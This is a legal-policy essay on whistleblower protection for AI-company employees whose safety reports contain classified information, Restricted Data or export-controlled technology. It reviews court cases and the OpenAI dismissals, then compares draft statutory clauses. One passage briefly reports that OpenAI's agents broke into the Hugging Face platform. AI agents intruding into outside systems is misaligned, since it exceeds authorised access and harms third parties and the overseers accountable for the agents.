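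The company would have to show that it would have fired an engineer who sent the same designs to the same manager with a note about next week's meeting instead of the whistleblower's message. If its records show that nine engineers knowingly sent controlled files to unlicensed colleagues over three years, and that it retrained seven, warned two in writing and fired none, it would almost certainly lose. If it had fired eight of the nine, it would have a good chance of winning, even if the managers were also angry about the whistleblower's message.

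Sometimes a report leads the employer to a separate breach. In *Koziara v. BNSF Railway* (2016), a track worker reported an injury, and the railroad's investigation found that he had taken railroad ties without proper permission. A jury sided with him, but a federal appeals court threw out the verdict because the report had merely started the inquiry that exposed the alleged theft. The Labor Department's review board had taken a view more favorable to workers in *DeFrancesco v. Union Railroad* (2012), holding that a worker's injury report contributed to his suspension because it had prompted the railroad to examine his record. If an AI company investigated a warning and found Restricted Data on the sender's home laptop, it would have to prove its case at the second stage under *DeFrancesco*, but might not have to under *Koziara*.

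If the company finds the laptop only after the firing, it cannot claim that the laptop was the reason. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), an age discrimination case, a newspaper learned during the lawsuit that a secretary it had fired had copied confidential financial documents. The Supreme Court held that the copying did not excuse an illegal firing but would generally rule out reinstatement and end back pay on the date the employer discovered it.

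### The employer's own duties

The employer's best argument is that it must answer to the government for what its staff do. The Commerce Department can fine the company in Report B for the engineer's email, even if no executive knew about it. A company cleared to hold classified information must report a compromise of that information. If an employee deliberately disregarded the rules, the company must also tell the government what action it took against them. If the government is not satisfied, the company could lose its clearance and then its contracts.

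Companies also have to consider how prosecutors will judge their compliance programs. Under Justice Department guidance, one factor is whether a company disciplines people who break the rules. An executive who lets a deliberate violator return to the same job with the same access may have to explain that decision if there is another leak. The executive may also compare the financial risks. LawAI puts the penalty for retaliation under SB 53 at $10,000, which is small beside a defense contract worth up to $200 million, even after adding the employee's damages and legal fees.

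The duties usually call for some discipline but not dismissal, which weakens this argument. The security rules for contractors provide for graduated penalties. A company could retrain the engineer in Report B, cut off access to the design files or reduce a bonus. To win at the second stage, it has to prove that it would have chosen dismissal over these milder measures.

The employer's position is stronger if a federal agency decides that the employee must stop the work. The agency might insist that the company take the employee off a project, or it might revoke the employee's clearance, and under *Egan* courts will not review the merits of a revocation. The company could then say that it had no work left to offer. That argument would be convincing from a small contractor that does only classified work, but much less so from a frontier developer with thousands of commercial jobs.

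### Selective enforcement

The employee's best reply is that the company ignores the same breach by employees who haven't complained about safety. Unequal punishment is among the best evidence of pretext, a false reason given to hide the real one. In *Carr v. Social Security Administration* (1999), a federal appeals court listed three things to weigh when a federal agency says it would have punished a whistleblower anyway: the strength of its evidence, its motive to retaliate, and how it treats similar employees who are not whistleblowers. The case does not bind a court hearing an SB 53 claim, but the factors suit the question well.

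The Justice Department's guidance also helps the employee, because one of its criteria is whether a company applies discipline consistently. A company that cites the guidance to explain a firing gives the employee reason to ask for its records of every other violation. Those records might show that executives discussed the same project with investors, or that the company had never searched anyone's phone before the week of the employee's report.

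A company can answer that most violations are accidents and that a deliberate one deserves harsher discipline. The distinction is fair, so the employee needs examples of people who knowingly broke the rules. A young company may have none. The lack of examples probably hurts the company more than the employee, because the company has the burden of proof at this stage and can offer little besides its managers' word about what they would have done.

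### The Sandia verdict

Shawn Carpenter's case came closest to testing these arguments before a jury. Carpenter looked for intruders in the computer networks of Sandia National Laboratories, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico that a Lockheed Martin subsidiary then ran. In 2004 he traced a group of hackers through foreign systems and found stolen documents about troop movements and body armor. He testified that his bosses told him to concern himself only with Sandia, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Sandia Hacker Gets $4 Million* (2007). He instead went to the Army Research Laboratory and then to the FBI.

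FCW's *Sandia backhacker wins $4.3 million judgment against Sandia Labs* (2007) reports that Sandia fired Carpenter in January 2005 for insubordination and for using its information outside the laboratory. Carpenter said the insubordination was his refusal to obey an order not to tell anyone about serious breaches of national security. By his account, then, the offense was largely the act of reporting. Sandia also complained that his "backhacking" of the intruders' systems was illegal. But in an interview excerpted in Schneier's *Interview with Sandia Whistleblower*, Carpenter said he had regularly used similar methods to recover the laboratory's stolen password files. If so, Sandia had tolerated the method until he shared the results outside the laboratory.

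In February 2007 the jury found that Sandia had fired Carpenter in violation of a public policy that favors reporting stolen security information to the appropriate federal officials, according to the Associated Press' *Jury awards fired Sandia analyst $4.3 million* (2007). The jury awarded him about $388,000 for lost pay, counseling and distress, and $4.3 million in punitive damages, more than twice what his lawyers requested. The forewoman told the Albuquerque Journal that jurors were upset by Sandia's lack of records of how it reached its decision and by its inadequate policies on hacking. One juror voted against liability because she thought Carpenter had not done enough to get permission before going outside Sandia. Sandia said that employees who "step beyond clear boundaries in a national security setting" should face consequences and that it was considering an appeal.

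The verdict shows that an employer can lose badly when it cannot document its reasons for a firing, and Carpenter won without the help of SB 53's burden of proof. The verdict is weaker support for the senders of Reports A and C, because a jury's verdict is not a precedent and because Carpenter took his evidence to the FBI, while the senders gave theirs to people with no right to see it. TIME (2007) reported that the FBI had asked Sandia for permission to have Carpenter work the case under its supervision.

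### An article that became classified

James Doyle's case shows how an employee can commit a breach without knowing it. Doyle, a nonproliferation specialist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, wrote an article for the journal *Survival* in 2013 that argued for abolishing nuclear weapons. The laboratory's classification reviewers cleared it, but within days of publication the laboratory ruled that it contained classified information. The laboratory dismissed Doyle in July 2014.

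Doyle and his supporters regarded the dismissal as punishment for his views. The laboratory said it was one of several layoffs caused by budget cuts, so it did not defend the firing as a penalty for the breach. The firing came well over a year after the article, which makes a direct link less likely but could also have given managers time to find a safer explanation. Doyle was stating an opinion to the public, and neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect that.

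The case suggests that when rules change, an employee who relied on an official clearance has a good answer to a charge of deliberate wrongdoing, and an employer that punishes them anyway appears to be enforcing its rules selectively. A private AI company cannot classify information on the government's behalf, but it can write its own rules on "sensitive information" and interpret them after the fact, as three researchers accuse OpenAI of doing.

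### The OpenAI dismissals

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people, whom news reports identified as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wang was a program manager on the safety team. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reports that all three had been posting about the dangers of AI. Balesni had written in September that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone.

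OpenAI says the three researchers it fired "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It said it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not give the specific reasons, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). On October 9 it added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes reports that the company searched the researchers' own phones. Their Signal conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organization Redwood Research, used disappearing messages. The company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three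 Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Each also described a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak said that OpenAI objected, verbally and never in writing, to how he communicated with METR, an evaluation group that OpenAI had itself brought in to examine the Hugging Face incident. He was its technical contact there.
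- Balesni said he heard that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", as Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece critical of OpenAI, quotes him.
- Wang said the reason was her access to an executive's email. The company had granted it for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported this within minutes.

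Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that OpenAI was writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time", and that conduct it considered normal a month earlier had become grounds for dismissal. If they could prove that, it would be good evidence of pretext and would undercut OpenAI's claim that they broke "clear policies". OpenAI could answer with the messages and files its investigators found, which it has not published. Disappearing messages might suggest concealment, but many people use them for ordinary privacy.

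No secrecy or export law was reported to be at issue. OpenAI's statements refer to company policies. Neither those statements nor the researchers' letter mentions classified information, Restricted Data or export controls. The dispute is therefore about the employer's own secrets, where whistleblower law protects employees most.

Even so, SB 53 might not help the three much. METR and Redwood Research are not on its list of recipients, and neither are the readers of a social media post. The researchers would need to show that they had warned someone on the list, such as a manager with authority over them, about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act's transparency rules. OpenAI would not have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway unless that warning contributed to the firing. The federal bill would leave the same gap.

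Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on October 29. Constantin reports that they asked what the three fired employees had shared and with whom, why that was a firing offense, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. A court would also want to know how OpenAI treated employees who mishandled similar information but had nothing to do with safety.

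### Evidence that no one may show

When the information is a government secret, each side may be unable to prove its part of the case. The employee cannot show a jury the file that made the danger believable, while the company cannot show how damaging the breach was and may be unable to describe its earlier violations for comparison.

The federal government can make this permanent by claiming the state secrets privilege. Under *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the privilege belongs to the government alone, and the head of the responsible department must claim it after personally considering the matter. An AI company cannot invoke the privilege to end a lawsuit, but it can ask the agency that is its customer to claim it.

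Sibel Edmonds, a contract translator for the FBI, had the kind of evidence that would satisfy the first stage. She said the FBI had fired her in 2002 for reporting misconduct and security lapses in its translation unit. The Justice Department's inspector general later concluded that her allegations were at least a contributing factor in the firing. But a federal judge had already dismissed her lawsuit in 2004 because of the state secrets privilege, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal.

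Secrecy can also help employers at the second stage, even though they have the burden of proof there, because courts may dismiss a case if the privilege deprives the defendant of a valid defense. In *Molerio v. FBI* (1984), a federal appeals court ended a rejected job applicant's suit after reading the FBI's secret explanation for turning him down, which he never saw and could not reply to. A frontier developer could benefit in the same way if secret records showed that it had always fired people for similar breaches. If the government does not claim the privilege but still refuses to release the records, the developer may fail to meet its burden.

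Some cases involving secret information end differently. Carpenter's jury heard a week of testimony about attacks on sensitive networks. The parties could agree that a file contained Restricted Data without describing the data, and the company could list only the dates and punishments of past violations. Congress has written detailed procedures for substituting this kind of evidence for secret details in criminal trials, but they do not apply to civil suits, so judges there have to improvise.

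The employee may also have reason not to testify, because saying "I knew the file was secret and sent it anyway" could help prosecutors. The Fifth Amendment allows a witness to refuse, but in a federal civil case the jury may hold that refusal against the employee. California's courts do not allow that inference, but a judge there can still stop people from pursuing a claim while withholding testimony central to it. An employee with a strong retaliation case may therefore have to ask for a delay until the risk of prosecution has passed, and go without the job in the meantime unless the judge orders temporary relief.

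## Draft clauses compared

Neither Congress nor California wrote a rule for reports that contain government secrets, so judges in these cases would have to guess what lawmakers wanted. The seven sample clauses below show how a few sentences of statute could remove much of that guesswork. No legislature or agency has proposed this wording, and a real law would need definitions and cross-references.

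### What reform groups have proposed

The most detailed amendments to the federal bill come from Gitau and colleagues, who published them in July 2026 for the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment. Their clause on going public would protect a worker in any of three situations:

- the worker has already used internal or official channels, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable time;
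- the worker reasonably believes that the danger is imminent and serious;
- the worker reasonably believes that the channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

Disclosures "involving classified information" would not qualify for protection. That exclusion doesn't mention export-controlled technology, so an engineer who feared an imminent disaster could post chip designs where foreign governments can read them. The bill's requirement of a "lawful act" might not prevent this, because the EAR arguably stop applying to technology once someone has published it. The exclusion also doesn't name Restricted Data, which a court might or might not treat as "classified information". The exclusion is also too broad, because a worker whose public warning reveals nothing secret could lose protection if the warning concerns a classified project. "Containing" would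 be safer than "involving", and the clause should name classified information, Restricted Data and export-controlled technology.

Several other amendments also affect secrets. One would protect workers who refuse an order they reasonably believe would break federal law, such as an order to send controlled designs to an unlicensed colleague. Another would cover reports of violations of state AI laws and add state attorneys general to the list of recipients. This second amendment would help the sender of Report A, but it would send more evidence to offices that have no clearance to read it.

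Gitau and colleagues would also delete the bill's requirement of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. The deletion matters for Report B because the engineer is telling the manager about the flaw for the first time, so the company has not yet had a chance to respond badly.

Another amendment would bar employers from imposing or maintaining any confidentiality agreement that "could reasonably be understood" to restrict protected reports. It copies a Securities and Exchange Commission rule. Companies that hold classified information must tell their staff not to share it, and under this wording an employee could call that instruction illegal. The amendment needs an exception for secrecy duties that federal law imposes.

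Another set of reform principles, *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, would let workers share potential trade secrets with oversight bodies, but not with the public, without breaching their contracts. That principle does not address government secrets.

### A savings clause

An illustrative clause could read, "Nothing in this Act authorizes a disclosure that the Espionage Act, the Atomic Energy Act or the export control laws prohibit. An employee who makes such a disclosure keeps the protection of this Act for every part of the report that those laws do not prohibit."

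The first sentence has many precedents, including paragraph (b)(5) of the trade secret immunity and section 5(c) of SB 53. By itself, it would only confirm how courts would probably read the Act anyway, and it leaves open whether an employer may fire the sender.

The second sentence resolves that question. In Report B, it would protect the engineer's message but let the company punish the engineer for attaching the designs. A court might reach the same result without the clause, though only after long litigation.

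An employee who can't give the warning without revealing the secret would gain nothing. In Report C, the theft itself may be classified, which would leave little of the report to protect.

Congress has also used a savings clause to protect whistleblowers. Since 2012, 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(13) has required federal agencies' nondisclosure agreements to state that they do not override employees' whistleblower rights. A similar statement in AI companies' agreements would not make it legal to share any secret, but it might reassure employees who have a lawful report to make.

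### Separate recipients for secrets

An illustrative clause could read, "An employee may disclose classified information or Restricted Data under this Act only to (1) the inspector general of the Department of Energy, the Department of Defense or the intelligence community; (2) the Federal Bureau of Investigation; or (3) a member of a congressional committee on intelligence or armed services, or a member of its staff who holds the required clearance. Such a disclosure is lawful if the employee follows the recipient's security instructions. An employee may disclose export-controlled technology to any recipient listed in section 3(a) who may receive it without a license, and other information to any recipient listed there."

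The Energy Department's program for weapons workers has a similar list. A closer model for the second sentence is 50 U.S.C. 3373b, which Congress passed in December 2022 for people who report unidentified anomalous phenomena, the government's term for UFOs.

That law requires the Defense Department to run a secure reporting system with cleared staff and to publish instructions for using it. A report that follows the system's rules counts as complying with the orders on classified information and with the Atomic Energy Act's chapter on offenses, which includes sections 2274 and 2277. The report also does not violate any "other provision of law relating to the disclosure of information", and nondisclosure agreements do not apply to it. Agencies and their contractors may not retaliate by firing the person who made the report or revoking their security clearance. If a report concerns a secret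 program that the responsible committees have not heard about, the department must tell Congress within 72 hours of determining this.

As a result, a contractor's employee who reports a strange object through this system has clearer protection than one who reports that an AI model can design a nuclear weapon. Congress could adapt the text for AI with few changes. It would have to extend the ban on reprisals to companies with no federal contract, and it should name the export laws, which the 2022 law does not mention.

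With separate lists, the employee must sort the evidence before sending it, which is difficult because Restricted Data often has no marking, especially if a model has just produced it. Employees could treat any doubtful file as secret, which is safe but slow. Because the sample clause uses the word "only", an employee who picks the wrong list loses protection for that file.

### Immunity from export penalties

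> *Illustrative wording:* No individual or employer is liable under the Export Control Reform Act or the Arms Export Control Act because an individual, to report a danger or violation covered by this Act, sends technology in confidence to the Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security, the Assistant Secretary of State for Political-Military Affairs or the Federal Bureau of Investigation.

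The wording follows the trade secret immunity but also protects the employer, which gives companies less reason to discourage reports. The 2022 law on anomalous phenomena is a second precedent because it excuses the disclosure itself, not just the sender's motive.

This clause, like any immunity for reports to American officials, would matter mainly when a file accidentally reaches a foreign server or contractor. It would not cover the engineer's email in Report B, but the engineer could send the designs to one of the named officials instead. The risk is small because those officials run or enforce the export rules.

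### An exception in the export rules

The Commerce and State departments could act without Congress, because they write the EAR and the ITAR.

> *Illustrative wording:* A person may, without a license, release technology to a colleague whom the employer has designated to receive safety reports, if (1) the colleague is a citizen or permanent resident only of countries in Country Group A:5; (2) the person releases only what is needed to show the danger; and (3) the employer records the release within five days.

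Country Group A:5 is the EAR's list of about three dozen close allies and partners. The rules already contain exceptions for federal agencies, so a new one would be most useful for reports made inside companies, like the engineer's email in Report B. If the manager came from Japan or Germany and the company had designated that manager, the email would become lawful, and the engineer could claim job protection under the federal bill as well as SB 53. If the manager came from China, the exception would not apply.

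Neither set of rules seems to have an exception for whistleblowers. But the Commerce Department has made exceptions for other public purposes. In 2020 it let American companies share some technology with the Chinese company Huawei without a license while developing international technical standards, because the companies had been staying away from standards meetings. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most such rules from the usual public comment period, so the department could move quickly.

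The Commerce Department could repeal the exception as quickly as it could adopt it, or override it for one company with an "is informed" letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June. The sample requires a record because people might disguise ordinary technology transfers as safety reports. The State Department would have good reason to refuse an equivalent exception for military data. Neither department can change the Espionage Act or the Atomic Energy Act, so Reports A and C would remain illegal.

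### The Stop Stealing our Chips Act

The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which the U.S. Senate passed on May 20, 2026, would reward people who report violations of the export statute or the EAR. A whistleblower would receive 10 to 30 percent of the fine the Commerce Department collects. A House committee reported out its own version, H.R. 6322, in April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). After the Senate vote, the legal website whistleblower.law described the Senate's bill as pending in the House. The bill will lapse on January 3, 2027 if the House has not passed it by then.

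The bill has no clause on reports that contain classified information, Restricted Data or export-controlled technology. It protects a whistleblower's job only for "a lawful act", the same condition as in the federal AI bill. It would create a secure reporting portal on a public website, but it doesn't require the department to warn users not to upload classified files there.

The confidentiality rules in the U.S. Senate text protect the whistleblower's identity but not the technology in the report. The Secretary of Commerce could share information that might identify the whistleblower with a foreign law enforcement authority, on whatever confidentiality terms the Secretary considers appropriate. The text doesn't require officials to remove controlled designs first.

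The rules on rewards come closer to the problem. A whistleblower who obtained the information through a crime normally gets no reward. There are three exceptions:

- the whistleblower reasonably believed that the disclosure was necessary to stop conduct likely to cause "significant financial harm";
- the whistleblower reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation;
- at least 120 days have passed since the whistleblower told a supervisor or a senior legal, compliance or audit official at the company.

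Congress might therefore pay a whistleblower whose job it would not protect. The first exception covers financial harm but not deaths or damage to national security, even though the bill is meant to protect national security. The bar also depends on how the whistleblower obtained the information, and it does not address someone who obtained a secret file properly and then sent it illegally.

The rewards could be large enough to make this gap important. In *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, Grunewald (2025) calculated that an insider at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could have earned more than $150 million by reporting chips made for Huawei. Rewards that large would tempt insiders to attach every file they have to their reports.

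The program would also give colleagues a reason to report the engineer in Report B. Someone who noticed the email could tell the Commerce Department and collect part of any fine it imposed on the company. Because the bill amends the export statute, it would be a convenient place to add the immunity for confidential reports to named officials.

### A notice first, details later

> *(Illustrative wording)* An employee may send any recipient listed in section 3(a) a notice that describes a danger without revealing classified information, Restricted Data or export-controlled technology. If the notice states that such information exists, the recipient shall arrange within seven days for the employee to deliver it securely to a person who may lawfully receive it. If the recipient does not do so, the employee may ask any inspector general to make the arrangement. This Act protects the notice whether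 or not the employee delivers the details.

The notice for Report A might read: "Our newest model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction. Managers know this and plan to release the model on Friday. I have test outputs that a cleared specialist should see." California's Attorney General could start asking questions the day the notice arrived.

Existing laws already contain parts of this procedure, such as the rule that lets an employee tell the intelligence committees that a complaint exists before the committees receive it. Under SB 53, a report of a critical safety incident must include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The Office of Emergency Services runs this reporting system, which members of the public may also use, but section 1107.1 does not list the office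 as a recipient for covered employees.

Employees may need help writing a notice that is specific but reveals no secrets. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously consult independent experts without revealing confidential information. An expert could tell an employee whether a danger sounds serious, but neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would clearly protect the conversation, because the expert would not be a listed recipient.

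The procedure works least well in Report C, where the employee may be unable to mention the theft at all. "I have classified information about a security failure at my company" is probably safe to send, but a busy official might not see why it is urgent. A court might also doubt that such a vague sentence describes a specific danger, so Congress should say that it is enough. Seven days is also a long wait if the company plans to release a model sooner. The notice can start an inquiry before the release, but it may not persuade a judge to stop the release.

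### A defense for honest mistakes

> *Illustrative wording:* An employee is not liable for a disclosure, and the disclosure remains lawful, if the employee reasonably believed that it contained no classified information, Restricted Data or export-controlled technology.

None of the three senders could use this defense, because each knew the file was controlled. It would better suit someone like James Doyle, whose laboratory cleared his article before deciding it contained classified information, or an engineer who attached the wrong version of a document.

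The defense would matter most against civil export penalties and against an employer's argument that an accidental disclosure was not "lawful", because the criminal laws already excuse many honest mistakes. Even the civil penalties may be a smaller threat than they appear, since the Commerce Department is reportedly reluctant to impose them without evidence that a company knew about the violation, according to Grunewald.

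The defense could also discourage employees from checking what they send, since an employee who never asks about a file's status can more easily claim to have thought it was harmless. Congress could limit the defense to employees who looked for markings and, if they had time, asked someone qualified.

The Daniel Ellsberg Press Freedom and Whistleblower Protection Act (H.R. 7930), introduced in March 2026 and now in the House, would excuse some people who knew what they were disclosing. According to Bill Sponsor's summary, *Daniel Ellsberg Press Freedom and Whistleblower Protection Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would require proof of specific intent under the Espionage Act, create defenses for people who disclose violations or dangers to public health, and let defendants testify about their purpose.

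That defense would be more useful to the sender of Report C, who wanted to expose the cover-up of a theft. It could also help the sender of Report A against an Espionage Act charge. But it depends on motive, and a leak can do just as much damage when the leaker means well.

### State arrangements

> *Illustrative wording:* The Attorney General shall designate employees with federal security clearances to receive reports that may contain classified information or Restricted Data. No other state employee may open an attachment to such a report. The designated employee shall transfer the attachment within one business day to the federal office named in an agreement under this section. The Attorney General may keep and act on any part of the report that contains neither.

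SB 53 has a looser rule. Section 22757.13(e) lets the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services forward covered employees' reports within the state government or to federal officials. Either office must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

The rule has no deadline and applies only when the state forwards a report, not when it receives one. It also treats all destinations alike. The greatest risk with a file of weapon data may be leaving it in an ordinary state office, and sending it to the right federal specialists would reduce that risk. A nervous official could read the phrase "strongly consider" as a reason to do nothing. The exemption from public records requests keeps journalists from obtaining the file but does not protect it from hackers.

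The state could do part of this without new legislation. The Attorney General could tell staff not to open attachments from AI employees until someone has asked what they contain, and publish a telephone number for questions. But only the federal government can grant clearances and decide that a state lawyer needs to know a particular secret. Executive Order 13549, from 2010, set up a program to give state and local officials access to classified information, mostly at the Secret level. Access to Restricted Data on weapon design would usually require a higher clearance.

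A formal agreement also has a precedent in the Atomic Energy Act, which lets states make agreements with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to regulate some radioactive materials themselves. California has had one since 1962. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let state attorneys general opt in to receive certain reports and referrals from the Commerce Department, which could write rules for sending them securely. The same channel could carry employees' files in the other direction, from California's government to the federal government, if the federal government built it to handle classified material.

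California may soon receive more of this evidence. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53 (Ziosi et al., 2026), urges the state to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. More detailed reports are more useful, but also more likely to contain information that state officials are not allowed to read. The arrangement also depends on cooperation between California and a federal administration that has been trying to override the state's AI laws.

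### Reports A, B and C under each clause

The table assumes that SB 53 remains in force and that Congress has passed the federal bill, with one clause added at a time. The sender takes any lawful route a clause offers and otherwise acts as in the original report. "Prosecution" includes civil export penalties. The leakage ratings are rough judgments.

| Clause | Job protection | Safety from prosecution | Risk of leakage |
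|---|---|---|---|
| None | A: probably for the warning, doubtful for the outputs. B: for the message, doubtful for the designs. C: probably none | None for A, B or C | A: high. B and C: moderate |
| Savings clause | A: for the warning only. B: for the message only. C: little or none | None for A, B or C | A: high. B and C: moderate |
| Separate recipients for secrets | Yes for A, B and C | Yes for A, B and C | Low for A, B and C |
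| Immunity from export penalties | A and C: same as with no clause. B: yes, if the engineer writes to a named official | A and C: none. B: yes, on the same condition | A: high. B: low. C: moderate |
| Exception in the export rules | A and C: same as with no clause. B: yes, if the manager qualifies | A and C: none. B: yes, on the same condition | A: high. B and C: moderate |
| Notice first, details later | A and B: yes. C: yes, if a vague notice is enough | A and B: yes. C: yes, if the notice reveals nothing secret | Low for A, B and C |
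| Defense for honest mistakes | Same as with no clause, since all three senders knew | None for A, B or C | A: high. B and C: moderate |
| State arrangements | A: yes. B and C: same as with no clause | A: yes, if the state recipient has the right clearance and a need to know. B and C: none | A: low. B and C: moderate |

The option with separate recipients rates best in the table, partly because the table assumes that the employee knows which information is secret and finds the right office in time. The two-step report requires less of the employee at the start, but it depends on an official responding.

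### Which clauses fit together

The notice clause and the list of cleared recipients complement each other. A whistleblower can use the notice to tell an ordinary recipient that something is wrong, and the list determines who may see the evidence. Under a state arrangement, California could keep the notice while a federal office receives the evidence. The exception in the export rules separately covers disclosures to colleagues inside the company rather than to officials.

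The savings clause conflicts with the immunity and the defense for honest mistakes unless Congress specifies which prevails. A clause with the words "nothing in this Act authorizes" a prohibited disclosure could undo an immunity granted two paragraphs earlier. The trade secret law avoids this by including the exception "except as expressly provided" in its savings clause, and an AI law could do the same.

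An exclusive list of recipients also conflicts with state arrangements. If employees may take Restricted Data "only" to the listed federal offices and committees, they may not take it to a cleared lawyer in California's Department of Justice. Congress could add state officials whom the federal government has cleared under a written agreement. Unless it does, the employee in Report A should send the state only the notice.

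The choice of wording would matter more under the July 2026 amendments, which would let the Labor Department fine a company up to 1 percent of its worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation. Managers who retaliate willfully could go to prison, for up to five years if the employee had disclosed a serious danger. A manager whose real aim is to punish a leak of chip designs would need to know whether the law protects the email, the attachment or both. If Congress adopts those penalties, it should also adopt the second sentence of the savings clause and state that an employer may apply its ordinary discipline to an employee for the prohibited part of a disclosure.
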